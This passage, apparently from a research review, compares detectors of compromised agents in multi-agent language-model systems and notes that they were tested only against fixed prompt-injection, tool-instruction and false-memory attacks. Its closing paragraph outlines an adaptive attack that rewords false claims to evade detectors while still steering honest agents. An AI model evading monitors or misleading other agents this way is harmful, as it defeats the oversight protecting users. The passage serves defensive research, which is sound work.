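The language-model detectors look mediocre overall but do better within action types, where Gemma 4 with six examples matched G-Safeguard with full labels. They can use the reasoning in a message, while the other methods mostly receive a compressed vector. But the 31B model took 6.2 hours on one graphics card, while the graph-based methods averaged nine minutes. Its AUROC with examples also varied by up to 0.38 depending on which language model produced the traces.

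### Fixed attacks and claims of robustness

None of the main experiments in these four studies included an adaptive adversary. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard were tested against fixed attacks, using prompts, tool instructions and false memories prepared without regard to the detector. MAADBench has no attacker. All of these results therefore belong at the starting point of the detection curve described earlier, before the adversary adapts to the detector.

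These studies do support a narrower claim, that a detector that doesn't learn from particular attacks can cope better with a new one. Miao and colleagues trained BlindGuard and G-Safeguard in the prompt-injection setting and tested them on memory attacks. BlindGuard's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.79, and G-Safeguard's was between 0.60 and 0.64, although G-Safeguard had scored well above 0.9 on memory attacks when trained on them. But the memory attacks were fixed, and they weren't designed to lower BlindGuard's score.

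The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks could be larger for agents than for provenance graphs. An intruder on a computer has to take certain actions, which the log records. An agent can word the same false claim in many ways, each with a different embedding. An adaptive test would search for wordings that evade the detector but still lead honest agents to adopt the false answer or make the harmful tool call. It would also vary the number of compromised agents, including zero.
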